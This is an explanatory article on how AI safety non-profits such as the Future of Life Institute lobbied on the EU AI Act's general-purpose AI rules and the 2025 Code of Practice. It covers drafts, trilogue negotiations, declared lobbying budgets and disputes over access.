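# AI safety organisations lobbying in Brussels on the EU AI Act

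## The AI Act and the safety groups that lobby on it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and puts conditions on others. It also places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks and includes the models behind chatbots.

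Companies, trade associations and rights campaigners lobbied on the Act. A few non-profits also lobbied on it because they worry mainly about severe harm from advanced AI, for example from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control. The main AI safety organisations of this kind in Brussels are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), The Future Society, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and SaferAI. They are most concerned with the Act's rules on general-purpose AI, which were not in the Commission's proposal.

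### A law built around purpose

The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product-safety law, under which the maker of a lift or a toy must show that the product meets set requirements before selling it. An AI system's intended purpose determined its risk class, which in turn determined the duties that applied. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) has in mind and describes in its instructions and sales material.

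A few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, were banned. A longer list counted as high-risk, including uses in recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 explainer by the Centre for Future Generations, an interested party, gives the example of a system that grades school exams. Its provider has to manage risks, govern the training data, keep records and arrange for human oversight. Chatbots only had to make clear to people that they were talking to a machine, and most other software faced no new duty. This sorting by purpose limits the reach of the law, which defines AI broadly. According to the same explainer, the final Act's definition of an AI system, read strictly, might include an elevator.

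The test works for an exam grader but poorly for a large language model. Suppose one company trains such a model and sells access to it without naming a particular use. The model matches no entry on the high-risk list, so the company has almost no obligations under the 2021 design. A second company then uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. That tool is high-risk, so the second company must document and test a product whose behaviour depends mostly on training it did not carry out and cannot inspect. The Centre for Future Generations makes this argument for regulating the model itself, and adds that one model can be used in hundreds of specialised products, more than enforcement agencies can track. Opponents answered that risk arises in use, that no developer can foresee every use, and that rules on the model would therefore burden harmless products as well as dangerous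 ones. The final Act regulates the models, after a dispute that lasted almost as long as the negotiations.

The terminology changed during the dispute. Drafts from 2021 and 2022 used the term general-purpose AI "systems". The European Parliament preferred "foundation models" in 2023, and the final law uses general-purpose AI "models", or GPAI models. The Act classes the most capable of these as having systemic risk, the possibility of large-scale harm, and places extra duties on their providers.

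### Where outsiders can act

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The elected Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers must then agree on the same text. Each stage gives lobbyists a different opportunity to influence the law.

The Commission first asked for comments before any draft of the Act existed, when it published a white paper on AI in February 2020. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent comments and also published an open letter from European AI researchers, according to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. A second round of public feedback, on the proposal itself, followed in the summer of 2021, and FLI's position paper dates from that August.

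The presidency of the Council passes to a different country every six months, and the country holding it writes the compromise drafts, which officials from national ministries then debate in a working party. The Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies each produced drafts of the AI Act, and the Council settled its position in December 2022. Because national officials negotiate the text, a lobbyist who wants to change it benefits from visiting the capitals. FLI has been in the German parliament's lobby register since January 2022 (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *Future of Life Institute*, 2026). Its stated aim on the AI Act is the regulation of general-purpose AI models (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *EU-KI-Gesetz*, 2024).

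Parliament changes draft laws through amendments. Two rapporteurs led its work on the AI Act, and each political group appointed a "shadow" to negotiate for it. Members of the Parliament (MEPs) proposed more than 3,000 amendments to the Act. Amendments must be written as legal text, and an MEP's office has only a few people to write them, so a group that supplies usable wording has an advantage over one that only offers an opinion. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023.

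Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as the trilogue. Outsiders have no seat and no official access to the drafts, so they depend on contacts. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) lists three declared meetings about the Act between The Future Society and members of commissioners' private offices, on 6 October, 23 November and 30 November 2023. The negotiators reached their deal on the night of 8 December. The list shows that the group had access shortly before the deal, but not that the meetings changed the text. It also leaves out meetings with lower-level Commission staff, which the Commission does not routinely publish.

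Much of the detail was still unwritten when the Act was adopted in May 2024. European standards bodies turn the high-risk requirements into technical specifications. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out how GPAI providers can show that they meet the Act, and outside experts and organisations helped draft it. The Commission also adopts implementing acts, which set detailed rules for applying the law, after a committee of national officials has voted on them. One of these set up the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models) and can alert it to systemic risks. FLI filed comments on the panel in November 2024. Few journalists follow this stage, and a specialist with time to read drafts can have more influence here than in a parliamentary vote.

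In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends the AI Act and several data laws. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, counts 138 participants in five Commission workshops on the package. Of these, 114 were companies and nine were civil-society organisations.

### The groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the most experience of public campaigning among these groups. It is an American non-profit founded in 2014 and run at first by volunteers under its co-founder Victoria Krakovna. It works on several technologies, and its priorities in Europe are AI and autonomous weapons. FLI's *About us* page lists Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who ran its European policy before becoming its global director of policy, and Risto Uuk, its EU research lead, who previously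 researched trustworthy AI for the Commission. According to the same page, FLI works closely with leading AI developers when it prepares its positions.

The Future Society also began in the United States in 2014, at Harvard's Kennedy School, and joined the EU's lobby register in September 2018, two and a half years before the Commission proposed the Act. It works more quietly, through policy memos, workshops and an annual conference, the Athens Roundtable. Its register entry describes its mission as aligning AI "through better governance", and it focuses on institutional subjects such as regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), the testing of models and the design of the AI Office. In September 2024 it still gave a Boston address for its EU office.

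The technology entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and the social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot launched CFG as a European organisation in March 2021. It was called the International Center for Future Generations until about 2025. It hired its first staff in Rotterdam a year after its launch and opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023, when the trilogue on the Act was already under way. In *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), CFG measures success by "real-world, observable change in policies" and refers openly to catastrophic and existential risk. AI is one of its four subjects, alongside biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. Its main complaint about the Act in 2024 was that developers of the most powerful models would check their own work. It asked for compulsory outside evaluation both before development and before release.

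Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, the youngest of the four groups, in Paris in 2023. It specialises in risk management, meaning how a developer should identify a danger, decide how much risk to accept, and show that its safeguards keep the risk within that limit. It grades AI companies on these practices and takes part in European standard-setting, where such methods can become the usual way to comply with the law.

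Two smaller organisations work alongside them. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank with a presence in Brussels, advises on AI policy. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), in Paris, does research, teaches and advises on policy.

Press coverage often connects these groups with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, using evidence and argument to choose among causes. Many of its donors prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. An organisation can share that priority without being part of the movement, and how closely each group is tied to it through money and people is disputed.

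Digital-rights organisations like the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now focus on what AI already does to identifiable people, such as facial recognition in public places, discrimination in welfare or policing, and the treatment of migrants at borders. Safety groups tend to start with the model and what it may soon be able to do. The difference is one of emphasis, and their demands sometimes overlap. In a 2024 explainer, CFG urged other jurisdictions drafting AI laws to copy the Act's bans and add more, including one on automated decisions about migration, the kind of demand digital-rights groups make.

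### Papers, letters and a website

Most of the safety groups' work is ordinary Brussels lobbying. They publish position papers, some with amendments ready to copy, and gather signatures for open letters. They also brief officials and MEPs' assistants, and apply for places in the groups that draft codes and standards. The Future Society's register entry lists the drafting of the Code of Practice, including its working groups and plenaries, among its targets. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls the organisation a "back office to policymakers" and quotes praise from Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, who worked on the Act: "No one else is using foresight for digital policymaking". CFG chose the quotation itself, but it shows that the group wants to reach policymakers and their staff.

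Unlike the other groups, FLI runs a website about the law, artificialintelligenceact.eu, which has the full text, a searchable "AI Act Explorer", a compliance checker for companies, and guides in several languages. It also publishes the EU AI Act Newsletter every two weeks. On the sign-up page (Uuk, 2021, in *The AI Act*), FLI now says the newsletter has over 40,000 subscribers and calls it the "go-to resource for EU policymakers".

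A notice at the foot of the page names FLI as the publisher, but the web address does not indicate a link to a lobbying organisation. Both the site and the newsletter come from an interested party. That does not make them unreliable on what the law says, and they may serve a small firm well if it is looking for its obligations. But FLI decides what to explain at length, and the site's menu gives a lot of space to GPAI models, the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and whistleblowing. The site also has a page on why one should work at the AI Office.

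### Declared money and staff

Lobbying organisations declare their staff, spending and funding in the EU's public Transparency Register. LobbyFacts, a project of LobbyControl and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, archives the entries. Companies declare what they spend on lobbying the EU. Since September 2021, organisations that consider themselves non-commercial have instead declared their whole budget and their main funders, and the form no longer has a field for their lobbying costs.

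FLI volunteers a figure anyway, in a free-text field of its register entry. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, an automated check of the register from March 2026, gives it as €446,619 for 2024, including salaries and the fees of a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. The table relies on this second-hand reading of the entry.

| Organisation | Money | Staff (full-time equivalent) | What the figures cover | Source |
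|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | €446,619 | 3.25 (six people) | EU advocacy; money for 2024, staff as of March 2026 | Longterm Wiki |
| The Future Society | €1,990,992 | 2 (four people) | Money: whole organisation, 2023. Staff: EU lobbying, September 2024 | LobbyFacts |
| CFG | €7,282,136 | 35 | Whole organisation, all four subjects, 2025 | Centre for Future Generations |
| Meta | at least €10 million | – | EU lobbying on all subjects, as declared in May 2026 | LobbyControl |
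| Microsoft | at least €7 million | – | EU lobbying on all subjects, as declared in May 2026 | LobbyControl |

Only the FLI, Meta and Microsoft figures are roughly comparable. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, calls comparisons of the two kinds of budget "factually misleading" because only a fraction of a non-profit's total goes to EU lobbying. CFG's €7.28 million pays for work on brain implants and solar geoengineering as well as AI.

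On the comparable figures, Meta declares at least 22 times as much spending as FLI. The gap in people is wider, as FLI and The Future Society together have a little over five full-time lobbyists, while Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports an estimate of 890 working on technology policy in 2025, up from 699 in 2023. The technology industry's declared lobbying spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

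These ratios overstate the imbalance on the AI Act. Meta's spending also covers data protection, competition, advertising and content moderation, while the safety groups put most of their EU effort into one law, and mainly into a few of its articles. FLI's figure also understates its reach, because FLI funds other organisations' work, including €365,000 of The Future Society's 2023 budget. The register is voluntary, and after a 2025 complaint by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, its secretariat found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending.

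## From exemption to regulation: general-purpose AI in the Act, 2021 to 2024

FLI objected to the intended-purpose design within four months of the Commission's proposal. The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, noted that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, often wrote about bombs and murder when it wrote about Muslims. The model had no intended purpose in the Commission's sense, so nobody would have had to look for that bias until a customer built a high-risk product on it. Brakel (2021), in *Feedback from: Future of Life Institute*, predicted that later systems would be more general still and asked for a "complete risk assessment" of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses.

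FLI's request for a "complete" assessment was demanding, since a developer cannot assess a use that nobody has thought of yet. FLI also wanted the planned European AI Board to be able to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions", but this proposal was not adopted. Its requests became more practical once the draft law had a passage on general-purpose AI to amend.

### Article 52a and FLI's rewrite

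The passage exempting general-purpose AI came from Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021. The Slovenian compromise text dates from 29 November, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Under its new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would not "by themselves only" bring the system under the Act. A company would become the system's provider if it used the system for a purpose the Act covered or built it into a product with such a purpose. The same rules would apply to open-source systems.

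Article 52a would have written the imbalance of the 2021 design into law. If a company built a recruitment tool on another developer's language model, that developer would have had no duties, even if the tool discriminated because of how the model was trained.

The exemption's defenders included some people who worried about advanced AI. The exemption removed doubt about whether the Commission's proposal covered general systems, and they thought having no rule was better than having one that didn't suit those systems.

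FLI published replacement wording in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) and again in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022). It copied the Slovenian definition almost word for word into its proposed Article 3 (a system that performs "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, question answering and translation), but reversed its effect so that the Act would cover such systems by default.

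FLI's Article 4a would require the developer to ensure that the system met the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". The developer would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, give users safety information and register the system in an EU database. Article 4b would require an assessment before sale with a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Under Article 4c, a company that adapted the system for a high-risk use, as in the recruitment example, would become a provider alongside the original developer, and both would have duties.

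FLI argued for all this mostly on commercial grounds. It took much of its argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, which had argued that an exemption would leave small European firms responsible for making American models comply with European law. FLI added that a single flaw in a general-purpose system could affect hundreds of products. The May paper also discusses bias, extremist content and leaks of personal data, but not extinction or loss of control.

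### The industry's case and the Council's answer

France took over the EU Council presidency in January 2022 and moved away from the exemption. National officials discussed France's requirements for general-purpose systems on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

Industry groups opposed the change. On 27 September, ten groups, including BSA, the business software trade association, published a joint statement (BSA, 2022). They argued that covering general-purpose AI would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and put "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI, some of them retroactive. They also expected it to harm open-source development and the use of AI in Europe. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, warned that Europe could lose access to general-purpose AI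 in high-risk areas, and asked for an impact assessment first.

The complaint about impossible duties was fair. The high-risk requirements assume a known use. A firm can test a recruitment tool for discrimination against applicants, for example, because it knows what the tool is for. FLI partly conceded this when it wrote "to the fullest extent possible" into its draft. The complaint about the risk-based approach is less convincing. If one flawed model can spoil hundreds of products, the model is a source of risk whether or not it has a use of its own.

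The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explained that some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act. The act would follow a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, and the member states would keep "the final say". Another clause released providers from their duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse.

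Corporate Europe Observatory saw this as a win for the technology companies. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, which it published in February 2023, used internal documents to describe a "fierce Big Tech lobbying offensive" on general-purpose AI and concluded that both the Council and Parliament had postponed the question. That was a reasonable reading of the Council's text, but Parliament went much further within months.

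### Allies with other worries

By then FLI was not the only organisation calling for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In June 2022, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) argued for coverage. Kris Shrishak, who wrote it with Uuk, worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. That October, a group of civil-society organisations sent a letter on general-purpose AI, which FLI lists among the key documents on its *EU AI Act* page.

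The AI Now Institute's April 2023 brief, *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, is better evidence that the demand did not depend on fears of extinction. Its lead authors included Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, both prominent critics of existential-risk thinking. The brief argues that developers make the decisive choices about data and design, so firms that build products on a model cannot fix all of its faults. It also opposes letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, which the Council's text in effect allowed. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* counts 57 people and institutions that signed in support.

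The two camps differed over testing. FLI wanted auditors to test models on a range of benchmarks. The AI Now paper warned that narrow tests would turn into a box-ticking exercise, and asked for wide consultation on methods first.

Parliament's committees agreed a text on 11 May 2023 that included duties for providers of foundation models, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) reported. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Parliament put the duties in a new Article 28b rather than leaving them to a later implementing act. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, document their models for the firms that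 built on them, and register the models in the EU database.

### The trilogue

FLI supported most of this but asked for more. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wanted Parliament's duties to apply to every general-purpose system. By their reading, Parliament's term "foundation model" covered OpenAI's GPT-4, which other companies built products on, but missed Anthropic's Claude, which at the time was available only as a finished product. They worried that a developer could avoid the rules by not letting other firms build on its model. Uuk had worked on the definition the month before in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023), which assesses four ways to define these systems.

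Brakel and Uuk repeated the request for outside assessment, asked negotiators to delete the Council's opt-out, and supported Parliament's plan for an AI Office. They added a demand for "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. Developers would ask business customers what they planned to do with a model, check later whether they were doing it, and cut off access if necessary. Their paper mentions chemical, biological and cyber weapons, which the May 2022 paper did not.

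In October Spain, which now held the Council presidency, sketched a tiered compromise (Council of the European Union note, 17 October 2023). Every foundation model would need documentation and testing. The most capable ones would also face independent audits and regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by outside testers vetted by the AI Office. Industry had already objected again on 29 September, when about 15 associations wrote to the negotiators asking for strict rules only for high-risk uses (Agence Europe, *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, 2023).

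Governments posed the bigger threat to the compromise. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct and model cards (short descriptions that developers write of their own models). FLI presumed the three governments wanted to protect two European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral also had good access to the French government, since its advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

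FLI responded with *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). Supporters of the proposal had argued that the EU regulates products, not the components behind them. FLI replied that OpenAI's models are products because the company sells access to them. It also had a good precedent against relying on codes of conduct, since X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation and the Commission could not stop it. FLI added that many developers already published model cards and that no outsider checked them.

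On 28 November the Spanish presidency circulated legal wording with what it called "very limited obligations". Developers' duties no longer included the outside testing and independent audits proposed in October. Developers could show compliance through codes of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted, but the underlying duties were binding. In its second 2023 note, the Council of the European Union also asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. A day earlier, several technology associations had complained in a statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), that the proposals regulated types of technology instead of uses.

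Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules, and the deal of 8 December kept them.

### What became law

Article 53 of the final Act requires developers of all GPAI models to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU under Article 54.

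Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by red-teaming, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft and attack.

Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common estimate of the total for a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold, and doubling both numbers raises the total to 2.4 × 10^25, which is over it.

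Computing power is only a rough sign of danger, but a developer can measure it before release. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission under Article 52, and can argue that the model carries no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Spanish draft of 28 November had set the threshold at 10^26, and the December negotiators lowered it to 10^25. At the time, only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini were thought to exceed 10^25.

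| Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52a, November 2021 | Exempt until someone gives it a purpose the Act covers | Nobody |
| FLI's Articles 3 and 4a to 4c, May 2022 | Covered by default, with high-risk duties as far as possible | The developer and a notified body |
| Council, December 2022 | Some high-risk duties after an implementing act, with an opt-out | The developer |
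| Parliament, June 2023 | Separate duties for foundation models | The developer, with independent experts as an option |
| Articles 51 to 55, 2024 | Separate duties for all GPAI models, and more for those with systemic risk | The developer |

FLI got the main thing it wanted, which was for developers to have duties regardless of how their customers use the model. It also got the AI Office, a requirement to give information to firms further down the supply chain, and a rule that a company becomes a provider if it turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one.

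The Act adopted other requests in a weaker form. FLI wanted every developer to assess misuse and meet the cybersecurity standard, but the Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. The Council's opt-out no longer exempts developers from their duties as makers of a model. A limited part of it remains in Article 25, which lets a company that has ruled out high-risk uses of its AI system withhold documentation from anyone who ignores that ban.

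The final Act does not require outside assessment of models before release, although FLI had asked for it in each of its drafts since March 2022. It also leaves out the proposed customer checks and the registration of every model. Instead of registering every model, the Commission publishes a list of those with systemic risk.

### The ban on manipulation

FLI had similarly mixed results with a request that had little to do with general-purpose AI. The Commission wanted to ban AI that uses "subliminal techniques" to distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. In *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), FLI pointed out that a stimulus is subliminal only if people cannot consciously perceive it, such as an image shown for less than 50 milliseconds. Suppose an AI system works out from sensors that a person is thirsty and shows them a soft-drink advertisement. The ban would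 not apply because the person sees the advertisement, even if they do not know why it appeared. FLI asked the legislators to drop the word "subliminal" and extend the ban to cover harm to society, such as damage to elections.

The final Article 5 keeps "subliminal" but adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which meets most of the first request. It applies where distorting behaviour is either the aim or the effect, so a regulator does not always have to prove intent. The Act leaves out harm to society, though it covers significant harm to a group of people.

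FLI can claim little credit for this. It acknowledged that the Electronic Privacy Information Center and many others had already asked for "subliminal" to be removed, and that the consumer organisation BEUC had objected to the need to prove intent. Even Google and Facebook had complained that "subliminal" was unclear.

### How much was FLI's doing

In *Europe must lead the way on innovating trustworthy AI* (2024), FLI claims "a central role" in the deliberations on how the Act treats risks from AI.

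OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late to explain why lawmakers brought general-purpose AI into the Act. France had drafted requirements by May 2022, and the member states' ambassadors approved the Council's text on 18 November. ChatGPT explains much better why Parliament adopted direct duties half a year after the release. FLI had been asking for these duties since March 2022, but the Council had put them off.

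Parliament also had its own reasons. FLI credited the MEP Axel Voss with proposing a version of FLI's default coverage in a draft opinion before the March 2022 paper came out. FLI may have persuaded him with its first paper, which came before his draft opinion, or he may have reached the same view himself. Several committees had drafted their own approaches by May 2022.

Lobbying for Mistral and Aleph Alpha can help explain why the text became weaker in November 2023, but not why binding rules survived. Three of the EU's largest economies wanted to drop those rules, and Parliament's refusal did more to keep them than any position paper.

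The other safety groups mostly got involved late. The Future Society proposed its own tiers of duties in September 2023, a month before Spain did, and met commissioners' staff twice in the last weeks before the deal. Both are consistent with influence, but the Spanish note credits its compute measure only to "very recent research". The Centre for Future Generations and SaferAI were still setting up in 2023, so neither can have had much influence on the Council's or Parliament's position.

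The best textual evidence of FLI's influence is the definition of general-purpose AI. In July 2023 Brakel and Uuk asked for a definition that applied however a company put its model on the market and that didn't depend on training with "broad data at scale", as Parliament's did. The Spanish draft of 28 November met both requests, and so does the final Act, which therefore covers a model like Claude even if its developer sells it only as a finished product. But AI Now had also asked for a broad definition, and the phrase about a wide range of distinct tasks, which FLI also used, was already in Parliament's text.

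## The Code of Practice and enforcement, 2024 to 2026

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify which risks to look for, how to test for them or how much risk is acceptable. A company could claim to have complied after a week of checks by its own staff. The AI Act left these details to the Code of Practice, which then became the subject of dispute among the companies and non-profits that had fought over the law.

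Nemitz and Oueslati argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a company that does not sign the Code must show that it complies with the Act in some other way, which takes far more work. They add that the Commission could adopt the Code without the companies' signatures and make it the official measure of compliance for everyone.

### Writing the Code

The Commission left the drafting to 13 independent experts, who chaired four working groups from September 2024. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk: its identification and assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal oversight. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned about losing control of advanced AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final Code followed on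 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

Nemitz and Oueslati report nearly 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a spring 2025 investigation with LobbyControl, reports that more than 1,000 expressed interest and that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

Most of them could not unmute themselves or write comments in the meetings. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said they could only react with emojis. They submitted questions beforehand on an online platform and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten.

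Participants could say more in written comments, but the deadlines were short, and many civil-society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process. This favoured groups with specialists such as Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, who works mainly on implementing the Act, especially for general-purpose AI. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council had to write down the names she saw on the screen and look them up afterwards to find possible allies.

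### What the safety chapter requires

The final Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all GPAI developers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Suppose a company is developing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Under the safety chapter, the company needs a written framework that defines levels of risk and states which it will accept. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with those levels. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it goes ahead, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable.

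The company must also protect the model against theft and keep watching for problems after release. It has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Act only requires reports "without undue delay".

This is close to the method SaferAI promotes. The resemblance is weak evidence of SaferAI's influence, because the aviation and nuclear power industries have long worked this way and several AI companies had published similar frameworks before drafting began.

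### The list of systemic risks

The most contested part of the safety chapter was the list of risks that every developer must assess. The second draft divided risks into a mandatory group and a weaker group "for consideration". The mandatory group included nuclear risks, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination.

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for the risk of discrimination to be moved. The third draft made the change, so developers would have to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that the companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

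Some of the Act's negotiators objected too. In March 2025 Brando Benifei, who had been one of Parliament's rapporteurs, Carme Artigas, who had led the Council's side in the trilogue under the Spanish presidency, and other negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) asked for a "clear, concrete and strong" Code and urged her to reject a weak one.

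The final Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to the list. Developers must still consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights. The Commission's summary of systemic risks, quoted in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), also includes "threats to fundamental rights". But a developer that finds none of these other risks has little more to do, so van der Geest's objection also applies to the final text.

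The four named risks are the ones AI safety organisations worry about most, so these organisations lost much less than the rights groups did. This does not mean they wanted discrimination removed, since the known requests to downgrade it came from Google and Microsoft, and FLI had raised bias in language models in 2021.

### Testing by outsiders

The safety groups had more at stake in external evaluation, which FLI and CFG had both asked for and the Act left out.

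The third draft of the Code of Practice asked developers to have outsiders assess a model before release unless they could show that it was safe enough without an outside assessment. The final version keeps the requirement but lets a developer skip the assessment if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

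An unnamed employee of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry had pushed back on external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The companies had more success on copyright. The second draft required them to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, while the third required only "reasonable efforts" to get information about those datasets.

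The result is a real but limited gain for the safety groups. The developer chooses its evaluator and makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies. A company that does not sign the Code can also propose a different way of complying with the Act.

### Reactions to the final text

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, as it had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta had called the Code "regulatory overreach". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it objected more to the copyright and transparency rules.

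CCIA Europe, an industry association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained that the final Code still put a disproportionate burden on AI developers. The complaint has some merit for small firms, but the safety chapter applies only to companies that can afford to train the largest models, and most of those companies signed it.

Rights groups had made the opposite complaint in an open letter, protesting that the third draft made it voluntary to take measures against child sexual abuse material and violations of fundamental rights and privacy. They also objected that the draft left the assessment of such harms to the firms that build products on a model. FLI and the AI Now Institute had opposed the same shift of responsibility during the negotiations on the Act. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, but others stayed because they feared the Code would be even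 weaker without them.

### The complaint about privileged access

In June 2025, weeks before the final text was due, Paul Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access. They said these companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and saw the latest version of the Code when other participants could not. Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission. Oueslati worked for The Future Society, which was taking part in the drafting and wanted a stricter Code. Their article cites no documents or named witnesses for the claim about access to the latest version.

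A few weeks earlier, Corporate Europe Observatory had published better evidence, finding that the chairs held separate workshops for companies that develop models. The reported list of invitees included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend and, according to sources, never received the promised minutes. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. Van der Geest says participants were told at that stage that only minor changes were still possible.

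Separate meetings with developers are defensible because developers have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, in which the Commission included civil society, though the Act did not require this, and gave developers direct access in return. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend, because the other participants could not answer arguments they had not heard.

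Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. There were far more of these organisations than developers, but individually they got no more time with the chairs than each developer did.

Corporate Europe Observatory also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Microsoft had chosen one of them, Wavestone, to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing customer privacy. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The Commission had not replied to the campaigners when they published.

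There is good evidence that access was unequal, but its effect on the text is less certain. The Google and Microsoft papers went to national governments, not to the chairs, so they show what the companies wanted but not why the chairs changed the draft. There was also a lot of pressure outside the drafting process. Vice-President JD Vance attacked EU regulation at a summit in Paris in February, where Virkkunen promised that the Code would bring no "extra burden". In April the US government complained about the Code in a letter to the Commission. Because the chairs needed companies to sign, even a developer that attended no workshops had some power over the result.

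### The Digital Omnibus

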